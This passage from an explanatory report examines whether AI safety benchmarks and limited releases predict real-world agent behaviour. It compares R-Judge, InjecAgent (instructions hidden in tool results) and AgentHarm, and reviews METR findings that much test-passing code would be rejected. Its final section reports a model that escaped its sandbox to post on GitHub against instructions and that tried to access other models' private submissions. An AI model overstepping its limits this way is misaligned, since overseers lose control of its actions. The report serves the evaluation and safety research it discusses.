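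Other researchers can't repeat the main analysis because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute called WildChat, which contains conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. WildChat is useful for a rough outside check of a chatbot, but it doesn't contain the long runs with tools that an audit of agents would need.

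### Do agent-safety benchmarks predict anything else?

A company that buys a model has no private records to replay and may have to rely on published benchmarks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether one agent-safety score can stand in for another, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Three of their benchmarks covered enough models for the main comparison:

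- R-Judge asks the model whether a recorded agent run was unsafe.
- InjecAgent hides instructions in tool results and measures whether the agent follows them.
- AgentHarm asks the agent to carry out harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes.

The benchmarks ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score (0.89 out of 1) but one of the worst InjecAgent scores (0.32), and it labelled only 4% of the harmless runs in R-Judge as harmless. Mistral Large tied for the worst AgentHarm score (0.24) but did well on InjecAgent (0.81). A company worried about malicious users would therefore choose a different model than a company worried about malicious web pages. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may score well partly because it can't complete the tasks.

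Li, Fung and colleagues found little agreement among four benchmarks across 12 models. Small samples can suggest patterns that don't exist. R-Judge and AgentHarm had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, suggesting that they measured opposing qualities, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

One of the scores is flawed in itself. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines precision (the share of runs labelled unsafe that really are) with recall (the share of unsafe runs that the model finds). About 52.7% of the runs are unsafe, so a model that labels every run unsafe has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

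F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe runs to some degree.

Wang, Han and colleagues then compared the benchmark scores with three outcomes from other tests: success on customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and refusing harmful requests disguised with known tricks (jailbreaks). The table gives rank correlations, adjusted for the models' scores on two knowledge tests. A value of 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking.

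| Benchmark | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (harmless runs recognised) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only the link between AgentHarm and jailbreaks is statistically clear, and its 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. This link is unsurprising because both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. AgentHarm scores did little to predict whether the same model would blackmail someone in a fictional office.

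The weak correlations don't prove that the other scores are useless. With about 20 models, the comparison with task success could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, and each model ran each benchmark only once. None of the three outcomes was harm in production, so the study shows how poorly some tests predict other tests. Behaviour in real use could be even harder to predict.

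### Passing tests and producing usable code

Researchers can compare benchmark results with real standards more directly in software development, because a project's maintainers can judge an agent's work. The evidence is more about usefulness than safety, but it shows what an automatic test can miss.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five models. Most of these changes had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones.

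METR divided each model's approval rate by this 68%, so a model whose changes were approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models' scores from maintainer review were 24 percentage points lower than their scores on those tests.

Some rejections were for poor style, which does little harm. Others were because the change didn't fix the problem or because it broke other parts of the software. Breaking other parts resembles the database agent's loss of linked invoices.

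An earlier, smaller study had a worse result. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of runs on 18 tasks, but none of the 15 changes that METR's staff reviewed was ready to use. The four that had passed the tests would have needed about 26 minutes of work each. The two studies' results aren't directly comparable, because METR's staff also required documentation and new tests, whereas maintainers in the later study were told to ignore missing tests.

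Agents in both studies had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a change after review, so neither study shows that agents can't write acceptable code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap may be different for the leading models of late 2026. The lack of feedback may matter less for safety, because a reviewer can't undo every harmful action.

Human approval isn't a perfect measure of success either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had accepted. When the researchers measured the speed, 18 changes delivered the intended improvement and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the software down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the change worked. A company that uses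 staff approval to check its forecasts could therefore count failures as successes.

### What limited internal use revealed

A developer can also release a model to a small group of its own staff and watch how it behaves. The agent then does real tasks with real tools, in runs that last for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught, and the company paused access.

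The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* describes a case in which researchers had the model work on a public challenge to train a small language model quickly. They told it to post its results only on Slack, although the challenge's instructions asked for results on GitHub. The model spent more than an hour looking for weaknesses in its sandbox, got around the restrictions and posted on GitHub. In another case, the model learned that other models had already solved its problem and tried to access their private submissions.

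NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that OpenAI says earlier models would have stopped at such a limit and returned to the user. This helps explain why the existing tests missed the problem. A short test or a replay of single chat replies would probably have missed it, because the failure took an hour of repeated attempts.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in production. Most benchmarks lack this kind of link between test and production. But the company also retrained the model, gave users more control and added monitoring that can stop a run, and it doesn't separate the effect of better alignment from that of the new safeguards. Tests built from known failures are also most likely to catch the same failures again.

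Limited use can miss rare harms, as any small test can. Even 1,000 independent sessions without harm don't rule out a harm rate of 0.3%. A developer's staff also do different tasks from its customers and are probably quicker to notice when an agent does something odd.

Internal use can also do harm, since the post on GitHub was public. OpenAI says that limiting and monitoring the release let it find the problems and pause access. But monitoring helps only if someone acts on what it finds, and OpenAI's staff had let the ExploitGym run continue after the June alert.
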